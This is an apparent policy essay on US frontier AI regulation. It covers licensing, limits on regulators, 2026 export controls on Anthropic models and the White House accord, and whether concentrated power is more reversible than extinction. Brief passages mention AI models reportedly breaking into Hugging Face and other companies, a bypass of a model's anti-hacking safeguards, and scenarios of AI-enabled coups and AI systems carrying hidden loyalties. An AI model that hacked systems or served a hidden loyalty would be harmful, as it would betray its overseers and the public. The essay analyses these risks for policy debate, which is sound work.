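A strict 30-day limit would shorten these waits, and so would leaving out models that developers never offer in the United States. But an agency with one team too few could cause the delays Sacks predicts, and it would need more reviewers every year as the industry grew.

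The FDA had this problem in the late 1980s, when it often took more than two years to review a drug application. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines, and reviews became much faster. The fee for a new drug with clinical data is now more than $4 million. A frontier AI developer could easily afford that, but critics say the fees make the FDA too eager to please the companies that pay them. The body Hassabis proposed would also get its money from the leading AI developers.

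Even a short review has drawbacks. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Sacks told Fox Business in June (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*) that America was only six to nine months ahead of China. A 30-day wait would use up between a ninth and a sixth of that lead in released products. The wait would happen once per model, and the developer could keep training the next one during it.

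The waiting period that Amodei suggested in November would do more to slow development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes it as a possible 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build more advanced successors. With two generations a year, the waits would total four to six months, though developers could keep working with their older models. Amodei wants this delay, so the slowdown Sacks complains about is partly intended.

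Thirty days may also be too short for the most important tests. Hong and colleagues ran an eight-week laboratory trial of whether AI helped novices with biology, but it was too small to give a clear answer. A reviewer with a month would have to rely on quicker substitutes, such as written questions, unless the developer had started a proper trial earlier.

The realistic alternative to formal licensing may be informal licensing. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic withdrew the models for weeks. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, an outgoing White House adviser, said soon afterwards that there would be no formal licensing. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government was already licensing models in practice and that nobody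 knew the requirements. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval of AI but considers the FDA's process better than this informal one, because the FDA has to decide on technical grounds and answers to Congress.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of approval. Airlines, drug companies and utilities face lawsuits as well as licensing, and liability gives them good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it works less well for catastrophes. Private insurers wouldn't cover a severe reactor accident in full, so in 1957 Congress limited what the industry would have to pay, now about $16 billion. A pandemic could do hundreds of times that much damage, far more than any AI developer could pay for.

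## What do advocates concede about state power, and how would they limit it?

Anderljung and colleagues proposed licences for frontier AI in 2023. In the same paper, they conceded that a government's authority to restrict models had "real potential for abuse" by narrow political interests and by corrupt or authoritarian regimes. They also wrote that licensing could centralise power in the companies that held the licences.

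They recommended giving the state a further power, to step in when a dominant company abuses its market position, along with public support for wide access to low-risk AI. On preventing abuse by the government itself, they mostly raised questions, such as where the authority should sit, which checks it needs and how little power it could manage with. They discussed centralisation in two sentences and government abuse in three. They conceded that if millions of people could afford to build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how people use them, which is close to what Howard proposes.

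The next year, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made a longer admission in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which examined how governments could monitor and restrict the chips that train AI. The 19 authors included several contributors to the 2023 paper, and some worked at OpenAI. Sastry and colleagues wrote that control over computing power was fairly widely spread, and that giving a central authority more say over it "carries serious risks", citing Howard. They warned that hackers could take over a remote off-switch for chips, that a register of who is computing what would attract spies, and that companies might use the state's new powers for their own ends. They added that centralised power has often suppressed dissent, entrenched inequality and led to bad economic decisions.

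Howard had predicted that enforcement would reach into people's homes. Sastry and colleagues replied that governments should leave consumer hardware alone, and could do so because AI chips for data centres made up, by their estimate, fewer than one in 400,000 of all the chips produced in 2022. They accepted that someone might eventually train a dangerous model on many linked gaming chips, and thought governments might then have to rely on other tools. But a government that had already built a monitoring system might prefer to extend it to consumer hardware instead.

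Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who helped lead that paper, later described a much greater concentration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) explores a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the work. If the partnership went well, chipmakers would sell it their newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively. Private training would stay legal, but the number of frontier projects would fall "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Belfield calls this a concentration of power, but notes that rising costs had already limited frontier development to a few very large companies.

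Belfield thinks a purely national project would be the most prone to misuse and the allied partnership the least, because allies and companies could object or withdraw, making it hard for one leader to make a dangerous decision in secret. But he expects Washington to make the final decisions and only consult the others. The threat to withdraw would also weaken as the project succeeded, since a company that left would lose access to the newest chips. Congress and the courts would have to do most of the checking, and Belfield asks for strong oversight from both.

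### O'Keefe's defence

Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author on the 2023 paper who worked at OpenAI when it appeared, defended it in an online exchange in 2025. Another commenter had complained, citing Howard as an example, that safety advocates failed to appreciate open-source developers' fear of concentrated power and so made needless enemies.

O'Keefe answered that the paper had acknowledged each of Howard's main points on page 31. It had also thanked Howard for his feedback. O'Keefe thought that Howard found licensing itself morally outrageous, so gentler drafting would not have persuaded him. He added that his own first major publication in the field had been about AI centralising power, and that several of his co-authors had also written about it. He argued that researchers should make the full case for what they believe, admit its limits and revise it after critics respond, because those who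 start from a compromise lose the argument to people who don't. He thought Howard's essay had, on the whole, improved the debate.

The commenter replied that one mention on page 31 was not enough for someone who sees centralisation as the main issue. After skimming a recording of a 2023 seminar on the paper, the commenter had more sympathy for Howard than for the authors. O'Keefe agreed that the paper should have said more about centralisation, but still thought there was a good case for some licensing.

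He also said that the authors had asked Howard at the seminar whether he would still want to publish an AI system if it were more like an atomic bomb than like voting. Howard replied that AI is not like an atomic bomb. O'Keefe objected that this leaves open what the policy should be if Howard is wrong. O'Keefe has a point, because Howard's hope that many well-armed defenders will find threats faster is a poor answer to a bomb. But the 2023 paper has a similar gap, since its few sentences on abuse don't say what should happen if the government that grants the licences becomes the danger.

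### Ball's teachers' union

A regulator's powers can grow even if its officials are not corrupt. Dean Ball, the policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, explained why in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while SB 1047 was before the California legislature. He assumes that over 10 to 20 years AI will threaten the income of well-organised groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups can put pressure on regulators.

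Ball then imagines a small agency that exists only to prevent catastrophes. If none comes, its staff have little to do and want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, public schools close, and the teachers' union demands action. The agency has no authority over education, but it does regulate the models the parents are using. Under pressure from legislators who control its budget, it looks again at a developer's safety paperwork and asks whether the company can give "reasonable" assurance that the model is safe. It sends a stern letter, then a subpoena, and perhaps sues. The next year, grateful legislators give it more staff and wider powers, though it may never have broken the law.

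Ball's scenario is hypothetical, and experience since then has been mixed. California's legislators cut officials' powers while drafting SB 53, partly because of industry lobbying. An agency in 2026 would have had plenty to do, since AI models were breaking into real companies. But Ball's mechanism requires only vague legal terms and officials who depend on politicians for money, so it could operate even in a busy agency. It is a good test of the limits that advocates propose.

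### What the limits would stop

Anthropic, which also wants a strong regulator, has proposed the most detailed limits. The blocking power that Amodei proposed in June 2026 went beyond anything then before Congress. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published at the same time includes a section on preventing overreach, but it presents the safeguards as options that legislators can mix and match. A legislature could therefore adopt the power to block and leave out most of the protections.

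Limiting the power to named risks would prevent the simplest version of Ball's story, because a complaint about school curricula fits none of the four dangers on Anthropic's list. However, Anthropic expects the list to change, and Amodei thinks governments may later need harsher measures if AI becomes more like nuclear material than aircraft. Broad wording elsewhere in a law can also make a narrow list less effective. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk fairly tightly, but its test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, so a verifier who thought AI tutors were bad for children would count fewer benefits.

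American surveillance law shows how far officials can stretch the stated purpose of a law. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress let investigators demand business records for terrorism and espionage cases. From 2006, a secret court accepted that this power covered the phone records of millions of people who were not suspected of anything.

Anthropic's framework would also bar the agency from acting on its own opinion of a model's danger. The agency could act only if a developer had skipped a required report, if the outside evaluator was unsuitable or had too little time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment had found a significant catastrophic risk. This would stop an official from inventing a danger. But the agency would still judge whether the evaluator was qualified and impartial, so an official who disliked a favourable finding could challenge the evaluator's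 qualifications or impartiality.

Protection against favouritism means holding equally capable models to the same standard. It would stop a government from blocking a critic's model while approving a supporter's equivalent, if a court could compare the two. With only a handful of developers, officials could usually find some difference between them. The rule wouldn't help in Ball's story, because the union wants to restrict every AI tutor, and an agency could treat them all equally unfairly. It also wouldn't bind officials who acted under a different law, as the Trump administration did when it used export controls against Anthropic's models.

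Court review can come before or after the agency acts. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, an order takes effect first and the company then challenges it. One of Anthropic's options would make the agency sue and persuade a judge before restricting a company, unless a catastrophe is imminent. In that case the agency could act first, but the restriction would lapse if no court upheld it in time. This option would prevent long, arbitrary bans. But a company with a launch next week could still quietly agree to an official's demands, and no judge would hear about them.

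How well courts can check the government also depends on whom the judges hear. The secret court that approved the collection of phone records normally heard only from the government. When civil liberties lawyers challenged the programme in an ordinary appeals court, the judges ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. Without access to the evidence, a company whose model the government called a threat to national security might not be able to contest the claim effectively.

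Private assessors would make it harder for officials to dictate a finding, but whoever licenses the assessors can still influence them. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce appoint the official who grants and revokes their licences. That official would have to revoke a licence if models the assessor verified turned out to be too risky, unless the assessor had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. An assessor would therefore risk its business by approving a model, and risk much less by objecting. But because developers could choose their assessors, assessors would also have an incentive to approve models. The bill would also let state attorneys general request certain reports, which would make it harder for one federal official to hide a finding.

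To stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate the evaluators and perhaps assign them at random. This would shift influence from the companies to the state. Anthropic also suggests that a government evaluator could eventually replace the private ones. The same government would then both make the finding and act on it, so the rule against acting on its own opinion would do little to constrain it.

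Anthropic acknowledges that few qualified assessors exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews an OpenAI proposal under which the evaluator could not block a release, and concludes that policymakers would have to build much of what the system needs. Until they do, a law that relies on private assessors would leave the work to a few organisations or to the government.

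A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it, would deal with rules that outlive their purpose. Advocates more often propose regular reviews, which leave a power in place if nobody acts. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review their thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year, and Anthropic wants an annual review of which developers the rules cover. Anderljung and colleagues suggested something closer to a sunset for individual models, in which a model whose tests had left real doubts might be cleared after, say, 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk.

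Expiry dates don't guarantee a serious debate, though. Congress set one for the power behind the phone records programme, then renewed that power several times before the public learned from a 2013 leak how officials were using it. The power lapsed in 2020. In Ball's story, each renewal would also give the union another chance to ask for amendments. And if Congress failed to agree in time, a safety rule could expire just as models became more dangerous.

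No clause in a statute can stop a later legislature from widening it, and Ball's story ends with a legislature doing so. Sastry and colleagues suggest putting a consumer advocate inside the regulator. The advocate could at least speak for the parents in that story, who are scattered and unorganised, while the union has lobbyists.

### The government as a user of AI

These limits apply to the state as a regulator of other people's models and do little to restrict how it uses its own. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Yet Amodei's greatest fear about government is its use of AI. He warns that automated drones might obey unlawful orders that soldiers would refuse, and that software could work out the private details of every citizen's life from data already for sale. He writes that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments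 or companies.

He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and make those used elsewhere accountable to courts and legislators. He would also stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. He wants anyone facing government regulatory or legal action to have access to AI at least as capable as what officials use against them.

That right would matter most if safety rules kept the best models from the public. Officials who wanted to use a restricted model in a tax case, for example, would have to give the taxpayer's side an equally capable one or not use theirs. The right would limit the advantage that restriction gives the state, but only if people could find out that officials had used AI in their case.

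## Would refusing civilian rules now bring harsher state control later?

Limits on a regulator do little good if officials can restrict the same models under another law without those limits. Some advocates see this as a reason to regulate early. They expect governments to take control of powerful AI one way or another, and think a law that legislators write calmly, with hearings and appeals, is better than orders officials issue in a panic after a disaster. On this view, critics who fear the state should welcome the modest rules now proposed.

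### From bad rules to a government project

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* made a mild version of this argument. The company urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could bring "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress without preventing disasters. It didn't mention secret control or a state takeover. It wanted companies to publish safety plans, governments to give them a reason to make those plans good, and any rules to be simple and narrow. Anthropic also described its own safety policy as a prototype for the law, so it would have found such a law easy to follow.

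The fear of a government takeover owes more to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an AI investment firm in 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, published that June, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would wake up to AI suddenly, as they had to Covid-19 in early 2020, and would refuse to leave superintelligence to a start-up. The leading companies would then join a national effort, perhaps through something like defence contracts, and do the crucial work in secure government facilities. But Aschenbrenner welcomed this, because he didn't think companies could protect their secrets from China, and he trusted the military chain of command and the constitution more than he trusted a chief executive.

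Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, called forecasts of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive", given that private investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry. They expect officials to add controls one at a time as their security worries grow, and to take over a company completely only as a last resort, though they don't recommend any of this. Their forecast is awkward for advocates because they also expect the line between regulation and nationalisation to blur, so a compulsory safety audit could be one of the controls that lead towards a takeover.

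### The steps in the argument

The full argument has four steps:

1. An AI disaster, or the fear of one, will make the government act.
2. If there is no civilian law on frontier AI, officials will use national-security powers.
3. Officials will use those powers more harshly than a civilian regulator would, and explain themselves less.
4. A civilian law passed beforehand would avoid this, either by preventing the disaster or by giving officials a better tool.

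After the September 2001 attacks, Congress took 45 days to pass the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, but more than a year to set up a commission to investigate the attacks. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, cites that commission as a precedent and wants Congress to create one for AI quickly. If an AI commission started before a catastrophe, deliberation would at least come before any emergency powers.

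The same history counts against the last step. Since 1978, a federal law had required investigators to get a special court's approval for wiretaps in intelligence cases inside the United States. Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to listen to some international calls without that approval. The existing law did not prevent the secret programme, but it did help later. It gave critics a clear standard once the New York Times exposed the programme in 2005, and the government put the wiretaps under the court's supervision in 2007.

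### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by 2026, so that year's events offer a partial test of whether refusing civilian rules brings harsher state control. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that gave developers a formal way to have the government review a model before release. The accounting firm EY reports that several companies had already agreed in May to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, early access to their models. The White House had shelved an earlier draft after its own officials and the industry worried about its effect on innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the final version, according to Fortune (2026).

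The following week, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a limited group of customers. Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including American businesses, instead of sorting its customers by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national-security grounds.

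According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers began to regain access the next day.

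Zafar (2026) complains in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained the controls, and notes that they followed a Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had also clashed with the Pentagon early in the year over military uses of AI, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* credits that dispute with bringing the question of state control to public attention. The timing doesn't prove that the dispute caused the controls, but without published reasons, outsiders can't rule it out.

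*Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) identifies the Export Administration Regulations as the legal basis for the Fable 5 restriction. These regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The 2018 law behind them exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and from most court review. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, by contrast, would include a quick hearing and a right to go to court, but a provisional order under that bill could last longer than the 18-day Fable 5 restriction. The export controls were harsher in their secrecy and treatment of foreign staff, but not in how long they kept the model off the market.

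The Fable 5 case therefore supports the claim that officials without a frontier AI law will use security powers and explain little, and it shows that they don't need a disaster to do so. It doesn't support the claim that civilian rules would prevent such orders, because CAISI was already testing models, the order on voluntary review was ten days old, and California's disclosure law had been in force since January. Advocates can reply that none of these gave a civilian tester legal authority. A compulsory test, which nobody has tried, might plausibly have found the flaw before release or shown that it didn't matter.

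### The White House accord

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a much more serious event than a flaw in one model's safeguards. If incidents lead to harsh state control, this one should have. Instead, on 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary accord. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of the arrangement.

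The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which also reports that the heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but didn't sign. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". The government neither appoints the auditor nor sets a common way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

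The accord is public, but none of its four promises requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. California's law is stricter because its safety plans are public and the state can enforce them. The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write standards, the kind of cooperation that worries critics who warn of a safety cartel.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, the six companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim to" have their board committees meet by that January date. Companies face no penalty for missing any of these dates.

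The accord is evidence against the prediction that refusing civilian rules leads to harsher state control. Even after the industry's most alarming summer, the administration asked for less than California already required. Advocates can answer that the prediction concerns a real catastrophe and that the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, in which case nothing that happened in 2026 could have refuted it.

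The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Amodei evidently wants more. Two months after signing, he again called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, Common Dreams reported. The modest rules that critics are supposed to accept have grown since 2024, when Anthropic asked mainly for published plans.

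### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on 4 October, five days after ordering federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Its head is Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's spy agencies as director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

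Congress passed no law to create the Force. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* says the administration doesn't present it as a conventional regulator, and its main job is to coordinate existing agencies' work. The Force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it will also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how officials could respond better using the powers they already have. Those powers include export controls.

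Putting a spy chief in charge of AI policy is close to what advocates warned about. But Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, a civilian regulator, and Trump has told the Force to consult consumer groups and religious organisations as well as companies. Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, surveillance and the White House's ties to the industry, so the Force may also face more public questioning from January.

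The Justice Department has gone further towards enforcement. In a memorandum of 13 October, made public on 5 November, it set up its own task force on "super intelligence", with members from the FBI and the National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the body will organise criminal and civil cases involving AI, act as the department's main contact with Clayton's Force, and advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation". It also takes over the work of an earlier task force created to challenge state AI laws in court. The same officials can therefore attack the states' civilian rules while building up federal enforcement. This fits the advocates' fear better than Clayton's Force does, though the task force has so far produced more plans than results.

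### Would civilian rules help the security agencies?

Critics reply that civilian rules could make harsher state control easier. A civilian regulator would have things a security agency wants, such as a register of developers, detailed records of how their models fail, and staff who can interpret them. Officials could hand all of this to that agency in an emergency. The register that Sastry and colleagues thought would attract spies might interest domestic agencies as much as foreign ones.

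The United States has suspended legal protections for civilians in wartime before. Federal law promised that answers to the 1940 census would stay confidential. In March 1942 Congress suspended that promise for the war, and the Census Bureau helped the army work out where Japanese Americans lived before the army removed them from the West Coast. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that the bureau had also given the Secret Service the names and addresses of individual Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

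Advocates can answer that the security agencies acted in 2026 without waiting for a civilian regulator. Commerce restricted Fable 5 without a federal register of developers, and Trump created the Force without a new law. A register would add little to the state's power, because the names of the five leading companies are already well known.

That answer covers the register but not records such as an auditor's file on how well an unreleased model can hack, which would be very useful to an agency that hacks foreign governments. Legislators could forbid the regulator to share such files except to deal with a named danger. A later Congress could lift the ban, as Congress did with the census, but it would have to vote.

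The argument about staff supports the advocates. Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He cites the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily. A civilian agency that had tested models for years would know more when an emergency came. Without one, a president who wanted independent advice on a dangerous model would have to rely on the companies or the intelligence agencies.

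### A government can have both

A government can easily have both civilian rules and security control, though the argument presents them as alternatives. After the Second World War, Congress gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission instead of the army. The commission still had extensive power. It built the country's nuclear weapons, owned its nuclear fuel and kept much of the science secret.

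The same overlap exists in AI. The Commerce Department houses CAISI, runs export controls, and would hold the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. The bill bars other federal officials from acting on the same grounds, which is the kind of clause the advocates' argument needs. But the Secretary could probably still use export controls, on the separate ground that foreigners might gain access to the model. The hearing and the right to go to court would be reliable protections only if Congress said that officials can't use another law to avoid them.

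There is good legal precedent for Congress binding the president in this way. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Several justices gave weight to Congress's decision in 1947 not to give the government such a power.

Truman lost that case partly because Congress had refused to grant a power, so it helps advocates of regulation less than it might seem to. A critic who distrusts both regulators and spies could ask Congress to narrow the export-control law, for example by requiring written reasons and a prompt hearing before officials cut off a model that is already on sale. That would have dealt with the worst features of the Fable 5 order without creating an AI regulator.

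## Is concentrated power easier to reverse than extinction?

Legal limits on the state can fail, as the promise of census confidentiality did in 1942. Some advocates reply that even if such limits fail, tyrannies have fallen, often within a lifetime, and people have rebuilt their countries afterwards, whereas nobody could rebuild after human extinction. On this view, rules that make extinction less likely may be worth having even if they also make a dangerous concentration of power more likely. Critics answer that AI could remove whatever made past tyrannies fall.

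### Extinction and lock-in

The argument owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to The New York Review of Books, he guessed that most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because killing the last 1% would also destroy humanity's future.

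Bostrom introduced the concept of *existential risk* in a 2001 paper. The term covers extinction and any other event that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides such catastrophes into extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. This dystopia is an example of *lock-in*, a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to change.

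These definitions support only part of the advocates' reply. On Ord's definition, extinction is always an existential catastrophe, while a tyranny that falls after 50 years isn't, however many people it kills. But a tyranny that never falls is also an existential catastrophe. Bostrom and Ord give a reason to fear permanent outcomes most, which helps the advocates only if concentrated power is usually temporary.

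Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, agrees in his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is "the lesser evil". But he thinks few problems that people once called intolerable turned out to be so. He particularly fears that exaggerated warnings of doom will persuade countries to form a world government, which could then become totalitarian.

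### Why past tyrannies fell

Caplan concludes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived mostly by accident rather than by nature. Nazi Germany fell because foreign armies defeated it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while starving millions of people.

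Change came from the successors of Stalin and Mao. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms. Caplan concludes that the new leaders could have continued the old policies but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for them.

He thinks they lost faith mainly because richer and freer countries existed, which senior officials were especially likely to see for themselves. A regime can protect its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting itself off, but then it stops learning from others and falls behind, until a stronger neighbour can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would escape this problem, since it would have no neighbours. So would a few totalitarian states that divided the world, as in George Orwell's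 *1984*.

This history is thin evidence for either side. Caplan himself says that the fall of the Soviet bloc basically counts as one observation. *Stable totalitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that every past totalitarian regime eventually gave way to outside forces, internal resistance or changing values. North Korea is an obvious exception, having lasted since 1948 and passed power from father to son twice. Caplan adds that authoritarian governments, which demand obedience without trying to remake human nature, have lasted much better than totalitarian ones. An oligarchy of AI companies and officials would probably look more like the authoritarian kind.

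### What AI could change

If concentrated power is most vulnerable at succession, AI could make it more durable. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI systems as capable as people could keep an institution faithful to fixed goals for millions of years or more. The institution would store many copies of a detailed record of its goals and repair any copy that changed. Its AI systems would apply that record to questions the founders never considered. If one of these systems drifted from the goals, technicians or other AI systems could replace it with an earlier version. The regime would therefore not need each new generation to believe in it. Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is technically possible if nobody outside the institution is strong enough to disrupt it, but they don't claim that it is likely.

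Some rulers are already trying to put off the problem of succession. Prospect says that Xi Jinping has abolished the term limits Deng set for China's leaders, and that he and Vladimir Putin have exchanged tips on how to live forever. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao might well still be in power if medicine could have kept them in good health.

A second weakness is that rulers need other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to remove Gorbachev, and their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader with enough capable AI systems could do without such people. They worry in particular that a head of state or company might openly make AI systems loyal to him personally, that someone might build a hidden loyalty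 into systems other people trust, or that a few people might have sole access to abilities useful for a coup, such as hacking and military planning.

A mass uprising would also be harder against a government that doesn't need its citizens' work. Caplan doubts that surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last much longer, since the Soviet Union after Stalin could already keep its population in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He is more afraid of a technology that could find secret sceptics inside the ruling party. In 2008 he had brain scans and genetic tests in mind, but an AI system that read every official's messages might find the sceptics sooner.

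That leaves foreign rivals. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications make it "highly implausible" that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. Open models lag only briefly behind closed ones, which supports his view, but if AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead could grow before rivals knew about it.

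All of this requires AI that reliably does what its owners want, which would be as hard for a dictator to build as for anyone else. Opponents could use AI too if they had access to good models and enough chips, which is one of the better arguments for Howard's position.

### A worked example

Suppose that a set of rules cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point and raises the risk of a regime with concentrated power by four. A regime that lasts for ever loses 80% of the value that humanity's future could have had, and a regime that people later reverse loses none of it. If people reverse a share r of these regimes, the expected cost of the rules, measured in points of extinction risk, is

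4 × (1 − r) × 0.8

The rules are worth having if they do less than 1 point of harm. If people reverse half of the regimes, the harm is 1.6 points, so the rules do more harm than good. If people reverse nine in ten, the harm falls to 0.32 points and the rules are worthwhile. The table also shows the results if a lasting regime is as bad as extinction or worse.

| Share of regimes that people reverse | Cost if a lasting regime loses 80% of the future's value | Cost if it loses 100% (as bad as extinction) | Cost if it loses 150% (worse than extinction) |
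|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Half | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Nine in ten | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Share needed for the rules to break even | 69% | 75% | 83% |

With these inputs, an advocate therefore has to claim that people would reverse more than two-thirds of tyrannies, which is a stronger claim than that tyrannies usually fall. If AI lowered the share reversed from nine in ten to half, the verdict would change even if the rules and the risk of extinction stayed the same.

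The four-point rise is the most questionable input. California's disclosure law could hardly raise the risk of tyranny that much, but a single allied project of the kind Belfield described, or a world body with the power to stop any AI project, might.

Caplan's own estimates suggest how much harm a world government might do. He puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last at least another thousand, at 5%. He would lower that to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raise it to 25% if only one country is left. If the difference between the last two figures is the effect of world government, and no such regime ever ends, then a world government is about as bad as 25 percentage points of extinction risk. That is close to a worst case. If humanity's future lasted a million years, a regime that fell after a thousand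 would take up only a thousandth of it.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, arguing that giving power to a global government would probably raise existential risk overall. After a reader objected, the post's author agreed that Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance and world government, and that he treats the threat of easily made weapons as one reason for such measures, to weigh against others.

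### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out the harm done by regimes that eventually fall. Caplan estimates that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and most of those regimes are gone. If half the regimes in the example eventually fall, the rules add a 2% chance of a temporary regime. If such a regime killed 100 million people, that chance would mean two million expected deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people now alive, so counting deaths under temporary regimes does not overturn the advocates' case.

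Counting the people who would live under the regime might change the comparison. If the regime covered the whole world, a four-point risk would mean 320 million expected subjects, four for every expected death the rules prevented. Someone who cared only about people alive today should accept the rules only if the regime would make life less than a quarter worse. Most of these people would also die before a 70-year regime fell, so its eventual collapse would be little comfort to them. The claim that reversibility matters so much depends on giving great weight to future generations, as Parfit did.

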